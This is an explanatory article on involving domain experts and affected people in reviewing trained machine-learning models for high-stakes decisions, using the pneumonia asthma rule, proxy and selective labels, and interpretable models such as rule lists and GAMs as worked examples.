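# Involving domain experts and affected people in designing machine-learning systems for high-stakes decisions

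## What a learned rule is and who can review it

In participatory model validation, people outside the team that built a machine-learning model review it after it is trained and before an organisation uses it. The reviewers may be experts in the field, people whose records were used to train the model, or people it will help make decisions about. They look for faults in what the model has learned from its data and help decide whether it should be used. Machine-learning models now inform decisions on medical treatment, loans, bail and child protection. Writers on the subject mostly use the broader terms "participatory AI" and "participatory machine learning", which also cover work at other stages of a project.

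### How a model gets its rules

Suppose that a hospital wants to know which patients are likely to fall ill again within thirty days of going home, so that a nurse can telephone them. It holds records of 10,000 past discharges. Each record contains features, the items of information that the model receives about a case: here, the number of admissions in the past year and whether the patient lives more than 50 kilometres away. Each record also contains a label, the outcome that the model has to predict: whether the patient came back to this hospital within thirty days. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a starting value b to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability p:

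s = b + w₁ × (admissions in the past year) + w₂ × (1 if the patient lives far away, otherwise 0)

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training means finding b and the weights. A program starts with arbitrary values, computes p for every patient and gives each prediction a penalty of −ln p if the patient came back and −ln(1 − p) if not. A prediction of 31% therefore gets a penalty of 1.17 if the patient came back and 0.37 if not. The program shifts the values slightly in whatever direction lowers the total penalty, and repeats this until no shift lowers it further. If training ends with b = −2.0, w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = −0.9, a patient with two earlier admissions who lives nearby has a score of −0.8 and a predicted risk of 31%. The same patient living far away would have a score of −1.7 and a predicted risk of 15%.

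The weight of −0.9 is a learned rule, a pattern that the model has taken from the data and uses to predict. In words, the rule is "living far away lowers the risk of coming back". In other kinds of model, a learned rule can be an if-then statement or a curve, and in a large neural network it may have no readable form.

Anyone who works on the ward could explain this rule. Patients from distant villages who fall ill again go to the nearest hospital, so the first hospital's records show no return. The nurse cares about relapse, but the label counts only returns to the first hospital. It is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. If she phones everyone whose predicted risk is above 25%, the distant patient gets no call. A reasoning error is a learned rule like this one, which predicts well on the data for a reason that does not hold in the decision the model is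 meant to serve.

Builders usually check a model with a held-out test. They keep back some cases, say 2,000 of the 10,000, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the labels on the cases kept back. One common measure looks at every pair of one patient who returned and one who did not, and gives the share of pairs in which the returning patient has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The test measures whether the rules carry over to new cases from the same source, so it exposes a model that has only memorised its training cases. It cannot expose the distance rule, because the 2,000 patients kept back also went to other hospitals and their records have the same gap. Deleting the rule would probably make the test result worse. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, note that models pick up correlations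 with no causal basis, which is why accuracy alone is a poor reason to hand over a decision. The best-known example is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

How much such an error matters depends on the decision the model is used for. A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can make someone lose their health, liberty, home or income and is hard to put right. The stakes are modest when a nurse uses the readmission score to decide which patients to phone first, but grave if a manager uses it to choose who gets the last bed on a rehabilitation ward.

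### Three kinds of reviewer

Domain experts are people with trained or working knowledge of the field, such as the ward nurse. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found domain experts among what they call "model breakers", people who can tell whether a model behaves sensibly even if they know little about machine learning. People in the data are those whose records or words trained the model, in this case the 10,000 discharged patients. Affected people are those the system will help make decisions about, in this case next year's patients, and their families.

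The groups overlap. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, separate "data-subjects" from "decision-subjects" and allow one person to be both. In their bail example, earlier defendants supplied the data and the defendant now in court bears the decision. A defendant with a previous case belongs to both groups. In lending, a person can belong to only one. A borrower who repaid a loan years ago and will never apply again is in the data but is unaffected by the model's decisions. An applicant whom every lender has refused has no repayment record to train on, but the model will still score her. Data-subjects may not know that a system was trained on their records, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, which makes them hard to invite.

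Expertise is also spread across these groups. Participatory work on child-welfare algorithms often brings in social workers, affected parents and government officials, according to *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025). The social worker is a domain expert whose own job the tool will change. A parent whom the agency once investigated knows what an investigation is like for a family, may be in the data, and may face the agency again. The children have the most at stake but the least access. A researcher on such public-sector work told Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (*The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, 2023) that children are stakeholders without any agency, because the law does not regard them as capable of deciding.

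Project teams tend to invite the people who are easiest to reach. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 projects and found that most recruited either the system's intended users or the workers who produce and label its data. Some left out groups that were hard to engage and only indirectly connected with the tool. For example, one project that built a tool for healthcare workers left out patients. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) found a similar pattern in 18 interviews with people who run participation in machine-learning projects. One interviewee said that the field was nowhere near having patients take part in developing algorithms. Cooper and Zafiroglu had looked for projects with a reputation for collaboration, so ordinary projects probably involve patients even less.

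### Where the review of a trained model fits

Outsiders can join a project at several stages, and the readmission score illustrates what they can still change at each one. The earliest stage is choosing the problem. Drawing on earlier work, *Examining the Values Reflected by Children during AI Problem Formulation* (2023) describes this as setting the goals of an intervention and translating them into a task that a model can learn. At this stage, a patient could ask whether the hospital needs a score at all, or just more nurses to make calls.

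The next step is choosing the data and the label. Here, a patient from a distant village could object that returns to one hospital are the wrong thing to count. While the team builds the model, outsiders can advise on features. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that he goes through the list of variables with the client's staff and asks which make sense for the purpose.

Participatory model validation begins after training, when reviewers can examine a specific model, including rules that nobody chose or could have predicted. The weight of −0.9, for example, did not exist while the hospital was discussing its label. Companies already do some of this with their own experts. Builders and domain experts write test cases on which the model must behave as expected, and a doctor in the same interviews described meeting about every three weeks to give feedback on models under construction.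 The drawback is that others have already settled the problem and the label by then, and changing either means starting again. The last point at which people can take part is monitoring, which happens after deployment, when any error has already harmed someone.

Later review is still necessary when people have been involved early. In *Is a Seat at the Table Enough?* (2023), teachers and students helped specify datasets for educational software. They valued the exercise but worried that harmful assumptions would return once they were no longer involved, and participants in every workshop asked to take part in later steps.

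How often outsiders get to see a trained model is hard to establish. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, coded 131 participatory projects by stage, counting a project more than once if it involved people at several:

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
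| Model development | 9 |

Evaluation is the closest heading to participatory model validation, though it is broader. Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census, because it depends on public documents found mainly through English- and German-language searches. In Kim and colleagues' 37 projects, by contrast, most participation was in building datasets and in deployment and monitoring. Kim and colleagues set out to include projects that use participants as labour, which would increase the share of data work.

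The research papers that Delgado and colleagues examined suggest that very little of this activity influences the rules themselves. All 80 projects took advice on the user interface, but only 8 let participants influence the type of model, its features, its training objective or the threshold at which a score triggers a decision. None let participants rule out AI as the solution. That last result partly reflects the sample, because a project abandoned at its participants' request would seldom lead to a paper about designing an AI system.

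### Where the practice comes from

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, follow the usual account and trace participatory design to Scandinavian work on workplace democracy in the 1970s and 1980s. *Designing Democracy* recounts how the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and his colleague Olav Terje Bergo worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union on planning and control systems in the early 1970s. The Utopia project, which Sjögren and Sundblad describe in *Co-operative Design*, started in 1981 at the initiative of the Nordic graphic workers' unions. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, names industrial democracy as the commitment behind this research. Large American companies took up participatory design in the same decades for a different purpose. According to Birhane and colleagues, involving users made office products better and cheaper to develop but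 gave those users little power.

The practice of asking experts to inspect a program's rules began separately, with the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. One of them, MYCIN, gave advice on infections. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by its builders, describes how a specialist dictated rules to an engineer, who entered them and reran old cases. The two discussed any errors, and the specialist then tried new cases until another fault appeared. This was slow, so *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) presented a program called TEIRESIAS to speed it up. In its worked example, a doctor rejects one of the bacteria that MYCIN has named. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible for him to check, and he confirms that it is correct. The search eventually shows that a different rule is missing, and he types it in. Davis had deleted that rule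 to create the fault, so the example demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how often experts find real errors. The collaborating specialists never used the whole program routinely. MYCIN's experts were also checking rules they had written themselves, whereas the nurse who looks at the readmission score first sees its rules after the model has been trained.

The two lines of work came together in machine learning from about 2018, as evidence grew that deployed systems served some groups badly. Of Mushkani's 131 projects, 124 began in 2018 or later. In 2020 the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, hosted a workshop on participatory approaches.

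### Two reasons for asking outsiders

The American companies and the Scandinavian unions wanted different things from participation, and the difference persists. Delgado and colleagues distinguish an instrumental motive, that participation leads to better results, from a normative one, that including the people whom a technology may affect is right in itself. In model review, the instrumental argument is that outsiders know things the builders do not, as the nurse knows where distant patients go when they relapse. This is an empirical claim, and a review that never turned up a fault would count against it. The normative argument is that people are entitled to a say in decisions about them, even if the patients spot nothing that the nurse missed. Data & Society (2023), an American research institute, similarly defines public participation as influence over a system's design and deployment,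 including decision-making power, for the people it is most likely to affect.

A hospital that only wants to find errors should pick whoever is best placed to see them. A few experienced nurses and some former patients who went elsewhere might be enough, and the hospital could stop recruiting when new reviewers raise nothing new. It would show them the rules, write down their objections and check each one against evidence. These reviewers don't need to represent anybody. But if the patients have a claim to a say, it matters a great deal who speaks for them and who chose those speakers. Deliberative democracy, one of the traditions that Delgado and colleagues survey, favours a random sample of the population, given time to hear evidence and argue. The patients would also need some assurance that a refusal counts, and projects differ widely in how much participation they offer.

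One of Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviewees asked whether "someone who only consumes a product needs to be included". The answer depends on what that person knows if the aim is to find errors, but not if the decision is about her own treatment or liberty.

The two aims can also conflict over how much to disclose. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a loan applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may fear that applicants who understand the model will game it. A lender interested only in catching errors could show the full rules to a few credit analysts who agree to keep them confidential. Applicants who claim a say in how lenders judge them have reason to reject that arrangement, however many errors the analysts find.

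## How an accurate model can reason wrongly

The asthma rule came from a project that doctors and computer scientists ran in Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia either admits the patient or sends them home with antibiotics. Hospital care costs many times more, and hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The researchers wanted to build a model that could identify low-risk patients, so that doctors could safely treat more of them at home.

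### The pneumonia models

The team worked with two sets of records. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. The label was whether the patient died in hospital. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had gone home. Its label was a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock.

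The most accurate model on the mixed records from the three cities averaged the predictions of ten neural networks, which pass the features through layers of weighted sums. Each network had 15,104 weights, so nobody could read the model's rules. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the type of model behind the readmission score.

AUC, the measure used in the readmission example, is the share of pairs ranked correctly. It stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots true alarms against false alarms at every possible threshold. The held-out test had 79 patients with a dire outcome and 607 without, which makes 47,953 pairs of one patient from each group. The neural network scored the patient with the dire outcome higher in about 41,400 of these pairs, and logistic regression did so in about 37,100.

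Another of the models was a list of if-then rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the asthmatic patients did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. If a hospital used this rule to decide who goes home, it would deny asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

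The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. If the rule list had picked up the asthma pattern, the network almost certainly had too. The researchers knew several ways to correct that pattern, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma rule, but as a single weight that a person could find and change.

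### How well documented the story is

Much of this account relies on what Caruana, who trained the neural networks, wrote two decades later. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that learned the rules but doesn't mention an asthma rule. The 1997 and 2005 papers don't mention one either, and only list asthma among the features.

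*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), a conference abstract, gives the fullest account of who noticed the asthma rule. The program produced the rule one night, and the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. Caruana doesn't name the person who first spotted it, and he says that questioning it took no background in medicine. The doctors' contribution was to explain the rule, more tentatively than in the explanation published later. They thought that most asthmatics were probably admitted at once, possibly to intensive care, and that asthmatics probably watched their breathing more closely and came in sooner.

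None of these papers tests the explanation directly. A test would compare asthmatic patients with equally ill patients who do not have asthma, check whether the asthmatic patients arrived sooner and got more intensive care, and see whether the difference in deaths disappears among patients who got the same care. The mixed records included asthma, place of treatment and intensive care, so the team could have done part of this test.

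The lower death rate among asthmatics could also have another explanation. The records from the 78 hospitals contain only admitted patients. If doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia whom they would have sent home without asthma, the asthmatics in the data were less ill to begin with and would have died less often even if intensive care made no difference. The rule would be a poor guide to who can go home under either explanation, but asthmatics' true risk at home could be quite different between the two.

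The team also gave up less accuracy than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. On the same 686 patients, the rule list had an AUC of 0.851, not significantly different from the network's. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but 0.774 when trained on all 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way it selected features may explain the drop. On the inpatient records, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

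The asthma rule and the famous accuracy figures may come from different data. Caruana and colleagues don't say which records produced the original rule, but they later found the pattern in the inpatient set. In the mixed set, an asthmatic's admission to intensive care with respiratory failure counted as a dire outcome, which would make asthma look dangerous.

### What the 2015 reanalysis added

Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model (GAM) to reanalyze data on the 14,199 inpatients. A GAM adds up one curve per feature, and people can read the curves by eye. The researchers kept the original split of 9,847 training patients and 4,352 test patients. Their best version, which also included interactions between some pairs of features, had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It contained the asthma rule too, so the rule was not specific to the old program.

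The new model also contained two similar patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and more aggressively. They said they would remove or edit both curves if further investigation confirmed this, but they did not report such an investigation.

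The chest pain pattern may have a different cause. "History of chest pain" suggests someone with a heart complaint who already sees a doctor regularly. But the 1997 list of the same 46 features instead has pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If the older name is right, the pain is a symptom of the current illness. It might still bring people to hospital sooner, or go with a less deadly kind of pneumonia. Because the feature's name had changed, a doctor looking at the curve could easily base an explanation on the wrong condition.

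Treatment may also distort a risk curve upward. The predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues wonder whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently in a way that raises their death rate. They also say the jump may be an artefact, because the estimates are less certain at that age.

### Risk under usual care and risk at home

Some invented numbers show how large this kind of error can be. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that a hospital's records include 1,000 patients with asthma:

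| Care received (invented numbers) | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Sent home | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All asthmatic patients | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |

A model trained on these records predicts 7.5% for a patient with asthma, which is below the average of 11%. As a description of the past, this is correct. It is a weighted average over the kinds of care that patients received:

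P(death | asthma) = Σ P(care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, care)

= 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 reflect what doctors did when they had no model. A hospital that uses the model to choose who goes home changes those weights, so it needs the death rate for asthmatics at home, which is 30% in this example. If it trusted the 7.5% and sent all 1,000 patients home, about 300 would die instead of 75. This problem is called treatment confounding because the records mix the effect of the illness with the effect of the care it prompted.

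Splitting the records by type of care would help but wouldn't solve the problem. Doctors presumably sent home the asthmatics who looked healthiest, so the other 900 would probably have faced a risk higher than 30% at home. And if doctors had sent every asthmatic to intensive care, the records would include no asthmatics treated at home, so the hospital couldn't estimate that risk from them, however many patients it added.

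### Why a held-out test cannot find the error

As with the distance rule, the records kept back for testing have the same flaw as the training records, so 7.5% of the asthmatics in the invented hospital's test also die. If we set other features aside and use the penalty that trained the readmission score, a model that predicts 7.5% for each of them has an average penalty of 0.266. A model that ignores asthma and predicts 11% gets 0.273, and one that predicts 30%, the figure needed for the decision, gets 0.420. The model that is most dangerous for this decision therefore has the best test result, and a larger test would confirm the ranking.

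The real pneumonia models passed their tests in much the same way. The doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die. One rule set that Ambrosino and colleagues tested labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died, which meets the target. But all 1,521 had been in hospital. They acknowledge that their method assumes such patients would be no more likely to die as outpatients, and Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997. The assumption fails for anyone whose risk is low because they are in hospital.

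The mixed records reduced the problem because they included people who had gone home. The neural network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, five of whom (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, five of whom (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The network therefore looked at least as safe while admitting fewer people. Cooper and colleagues estimated that American emergency departments could save about $1.5 billion a year by following it.

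However, 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the comparison assumes they would have had the same outcomes at home. According to the published counts, two of the 262 patients who were treated at home (0.8%) had a dire outcome, compared with three of the 132 (2.3%) who received hospital care. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the patients whose outcomes at home are unknown seem to have been sicker. Cooper and colleagues state the assumption and call their estimates preliminary.

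To learn how a decision affects patients, researchers have to vary the decision. The 1997 paper points out that assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital at random would be unethical, because some severely ill people would be sent home. It suggests randomising the doctors instead, so that only some see the model's prediction, and comparing how their patients fare. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

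### Labels that measure the wrong thing

In the pneumonia records, the label was death, which doctors wanted to prevent. A proxy label can cause a reasoning error even when treatment plays no part. The standard example is an American health-care tool that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 and Prabhakaran and Martin (2020) describe. The tool was meant to find patients with complex health needs and offer them places on special programmes. Its developers built it to identify the patients with the highest health-care costs because they assumed that people with greater needs would have spent more in the past.

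That assumption did not account for unequal access to care. Black Americans have historically had less access, which affects how much they spend. The tool therefore tended to rate Black patients as lower-risk than they were and denied them the extra help.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two women have equally severe heart failure and diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and misses appointments because she can't get time off work, and her care costs $7,000. If a model predicts both costs exactly, a held-out test will show it to be perfectly accurate for both women, because the test compares predicted cost with actual cost. But a programme that accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 will take only the first. This can happen even if the model has no data on race, because past bills and visits already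 reflect the difference in access.

Prabhakaran and Martin argue that people with experience of the American health system could have flagged the faulty assumption if they had helped formulate the problem. That is plausible, but they cite no trial of it on this tool. The assumption is also much harder to notice than the asthma rule. "People with high past costs need more care" sounds sensible, and a reviewer would have to know about patients who need care and don't get it to see the flaw.

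### Labels that exist only for some people

Sometimes the label measures the right thing but exists only for people whom somebody chose to examine. Researchers call these selective labels. For example, the 14,199 inpatient records cover only patients whom doctors admitted, and there is no record of whether those they sent home lived or died.

Fraud detection has the same difficulty, because an office only knows the truth about the claims it investigates. Imagine a city with two districts, each with 5,000 benefit claims, 4% of them fraudulent. Inspectors check 1,000 randomly chosen claims in the north and find 40 frauds. They check 100 in the south and find 4. If the builders label every unchecked claim as honest, the recorded fraud rate is 0.8% in the north and 0.08% in the south. A model trained on these labels will learn that fraud is ten times as likely in the north, only because inspectors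 checked ten times as many claims there.

Leaving out the unchecked claims would fix this case, since both districts would then show 4%, but only because the inspectors chose whom to visit at random. Suppose they had instead visited 100 people in the south whose neighbours had reported them, and found 30 frauds. The records would then show 30% in the south and 4% in the north, and the model would learn the opposite rule. The model would do well on a held-out test in both cases. If the office then sends its inspectors wherever the model predicts fraud, the next round of labels will be even more biased in the same way.

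### Missing values that look normal

The recorded values of a feature can also mislead. In the inpatient records, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero. The company that compiled the data entered zero when a value was either in the normal range, which for heart rate meant up to 124 beats a minute, or missing from the medical record. Cooper and colleagues explained this in 1997 and warned that nobody could tell the two cases apart afterwards. Caruana and colleagues came across the problem again in 2015 because the model's heart-rate curve had an odd shape. They found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes most healthy people.

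A zero that stands for a missing value can still help to predict deaths. The model treats an unmeasured level of blood urea nitrogen, which doctors measure to check the kidneys, as a sign of lower risk. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors usually don't order the test for patients who look healthy. The rule holds only if a missing value means that somebody looked at the patient and saw no cause for concern. If an ambulance brings in an unconscious patient and the staff begin treatment before recording anything, the zeros in her record will lower her predicted risk.

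The model could also fail in a hospital with more complete records. If the new hospital's monitors record every heart rate, most patients will have values such as 75 or 90, for which the model has no training cases. The original held-out test would reveal neither problem.

### A rule that suits one use and not another

The same learned rule can be right for one user and wrong for another. Caruana compares a hospital with an insurance company that wants to predict deaths to set prices and reserves. The insurer should use the asthma rule because its asthmatic customers will get the usual fast treatment if they catch pneumonia. In the invented example, 7.5% is therefore the right figure for its accounts. The hospital is deciding whether to give that treatment, so it needs the 30% figure.

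The insurer's figure also depends on what hospitals do. If hospitals started sending asthmatics home because a model rated them low-risk, more asthmatics would die, and the insurer's predictions would become wrong too.

A reviewer therefore can't tell from a curve alone whether it is a reasoning error, without also knowing what someone will do with the score. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. He has worked on such models since the 1990s, but he gave no count to support this, and he also develops the readable models he recommends as the remedy. The pneumonia data alone provide one clear case and a few suspected ones.

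### What a reviewer would need to know

None of these errors takes much knowledge of machine learning to recognise. Most of what a reviewer needs is knowledge of how the records came to exist and what will happen to people once the model is in use. Different people have different parts of it:

| Source of the error | What would expose it | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Which patients get faster or more intensive care, and why | Doctors and nurses; patients who learned to seek help early |
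| Proxy label | Who has the need but doesn't appear in the measure | People who went without care; community health workers |
| Selective labels | How staff chose whom to examine or admit | Inspectors, caseworkers and admitting doctors; people who were investigated |
| Missing values | What a zero or a blank means, and when staff leave one | Nurses, records staff and whoever compiled the data |
| Change of use | What the organisation will do with the score | Managers and the staff who will act on it |

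Some errors are much easier to notice than others. The asthma rule contradicts what most people expect, so the builders questioned it before any doctor saw it. The heart-rate curve looked strange enough that they checked the data. A rule that links high costs to high need wouldn't surprise anyone on the team, so it takes someone with different experience to object.

Domain experts can also be wrong about why a model learned a pattern. The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule is convincing, but the published papers don't test it, and the explanation of the chest pain pattern may rest on a misleading feature name. A reviewer's explanation still gives the builders something specific to check in the records, such as whether patients with asthma went to intensive care more often.

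Sometimes a gap in what a model has learned produces no strange rule or curve for a reviewer to question. In the same interview, Caruana described a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff always follow the policy, the records contain no such patient who went without aspirin, so a model can't learn what would happen to one. Someone who works on the ward would have to mention the aspirin without being asked.

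## Showing a model's rules to people who did not build it

The ward nurse can question the distance rule only if somebody shows it to her in a form she can read. This is easy with some models because their whole calculation fits on a page or in a set of graphs. Researchers call these interpretable models and the rest black boxes, either because the calculation is too complicated to follow or because its owner keeps it secret.

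### Rule lists and points scores

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that fits the case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that a program learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

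1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the entire model. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences, and a defence lawyer can question that without knowing statistics. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) recommends showing each rule's support, which is the amount of data behind it, and its confidence, which is how certain the model is when the rule applies.

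A points score adds up small whole numbers. Another of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It takes a point away from anyone aged 40 or over. The total corresponds to a risk:

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
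|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone released at 24 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has two points and a predicted risk of 73.1%. The same person released at 25 would have one point and a predicted risk of 50%. A reviewer can immediately see this drop and ask whether it makes sense.

### Reading a shape graph

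A GAM, the type of model used in the pneumonia reanalysis, replaces the points with curves, so risk can rise gradually with age or level off. Its formula is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected value of the label, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability p. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, xⱼ is the patient's value for that feature, and β₀ is a starting value. The function g puts the probability on a scale where the features' contributions can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually the log-odds, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The readmission score is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that points scores are also a special case of GAMs. In the table above, each point adds 1 to the log-odds.

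Older GAMs mostly used smooth curves. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the earlier trees' error. According to *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023), this captures finer detail and makes EBMs more accurate.

A shape graph plots one of these curves, with the feature along the bottom and its contribution to the log-odds up the side. Builders usually shift each curve so that its average over the training cases is zero. Values above zero then mean higher risk than average, and values below zero mean lower risk.

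The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues shows how to get from the graph to a probability. About 10% of patients died, which corresponds to a starting score of −2.2. The age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the other curves contribute nothing, the reader adds these numbers and converts the total with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), the formula from the readmission example:

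| Patient | Total score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 | −2.2 − 0.27 = −2.47 | 7.8% |
| Aged 45, high fever | −2.47 + 1 = −1.47 | 18.7% |
| Aged 86 | −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85 | 13.6% |
| Aged 86, high fever | −1.85 + 1 = −0.85 | 29.9% |

The fever multiplies the odds of death by 2.7 for both patients, but it adds 11 percentage points for the younger one and 16 for the older. Log-odds are easy to misread. Caruana and colleagues write that a contribution of more than 1.5 triples a patient's odds, but it multiplies them by about 4.5. Reviewers who think in percentages would probably do better with a table like this one beside the graph.

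Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A pairwise term appears as a heat map, a grid whose colours show the contribution of each combination of values. In the pneumonia model, the map for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients, although risk rises with age in people without cancer. The separate curves for age and cancer do not show this. Caruana and colleagues consider the maps readable, while *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) says they give up some interpretability for accuracy. It also says the main advantage of these graphs is that they describe exactly how a GAM computes its prediction.

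### What a reader needs beside the graph

A curve looks equally reliable where it is based on five patients and where it is based on five thousand, so Caruana and colleagues would put a histogram with each graph to show how many cases each part is based on. In their model, the risk of death seems to fall after age 100. They suspect that the fall isn't real, because very few patients were over 95. Yet they also suggest in a footnote that people who live that long may have unusually good genes, which shows how easy it is to think of a reason for a pattern that may be an accident.

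Error bars help with the same problem. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 random resamples of the data and drew bars to show how much each part of the curve varied. Wide bars mean that the curve depends heavily on which patients were in the sample. But a rule can have narrow bars and still be unsafe to use. With enough asthmatic patients, the asthma rule would have very narrow bars, because the pattern really is in the records.

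Reviewers also need to know the feature's normal range and how staff recorded it, including what a zero means. They should also see which other features the model uses. Related features jointly contribute to the prediction, so the curve can change if builders add or remove one and retrain. A curve may look odd only because another one offsets it. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a model built from simple threshold rules, warns that such rules may reflect how people took the measurements, and that nobody should treat them as diagnostic thresholds until domain experts have checked them.

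For models with fewer than about 50 graphs, Caruana and colleagues recommend arranging the graphs in the order and groups that experts already know, such as medical history followed by laboratory tests. They use the same vertical scale on every graph, so that a tall curve always means a large effect. They also draw graphs for yes-or-no features, because some readers are less comfortable with numbers. They base this advice on experience and did not test it on readers.

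### When there are thousands of features

Caruana and colleagues also built a readmission model for a large hospital, with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. A reviewer who spent one minute on each term's graph would need 74 hours to see them all. The researchers instead showed the predictions for three patients, each with the six terms that most raised that patient's risk.

Listing the six terms that raise a patient's risk score most works for explaining why the score is high, but it is a poor way to find reasoning errors. The asthma rule lowers the predicted risk, so it would come near the bottom of an asthmatic patient's ranking and be left out. Ranking terms by their importance to the whole model can also hide errors, because a rule about a rare illness hardly affects overall accuracy, even if it is dangerous for the people who have that illness.

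Large models also spread one idea over several graphs. One patient's score included four counts of hospital stays, covering the patient's whole history and the past 12, 6 and 3 months. Each count added only 0.21 to 0.31 to the score, but together they added 1.11, which triples the odds. Builders could reduce both problems by grouping related terms and giving reviewers separate lists of the terms that lower risk most. They could also let reviewers search for the conditions they know about.

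### The dispute over black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to black boxes. Her main reason is that black boxes are often no more accurate when the data are tables of meaningful features. For example, American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 items of information about each person, but Rudin says it was no more accurate in Broward County than the short rule list above. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

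Rudin argues that interpretable models can end up more accurate because other people can help correct them. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she recalls a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could comment on the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team fix the data and refine the problem.

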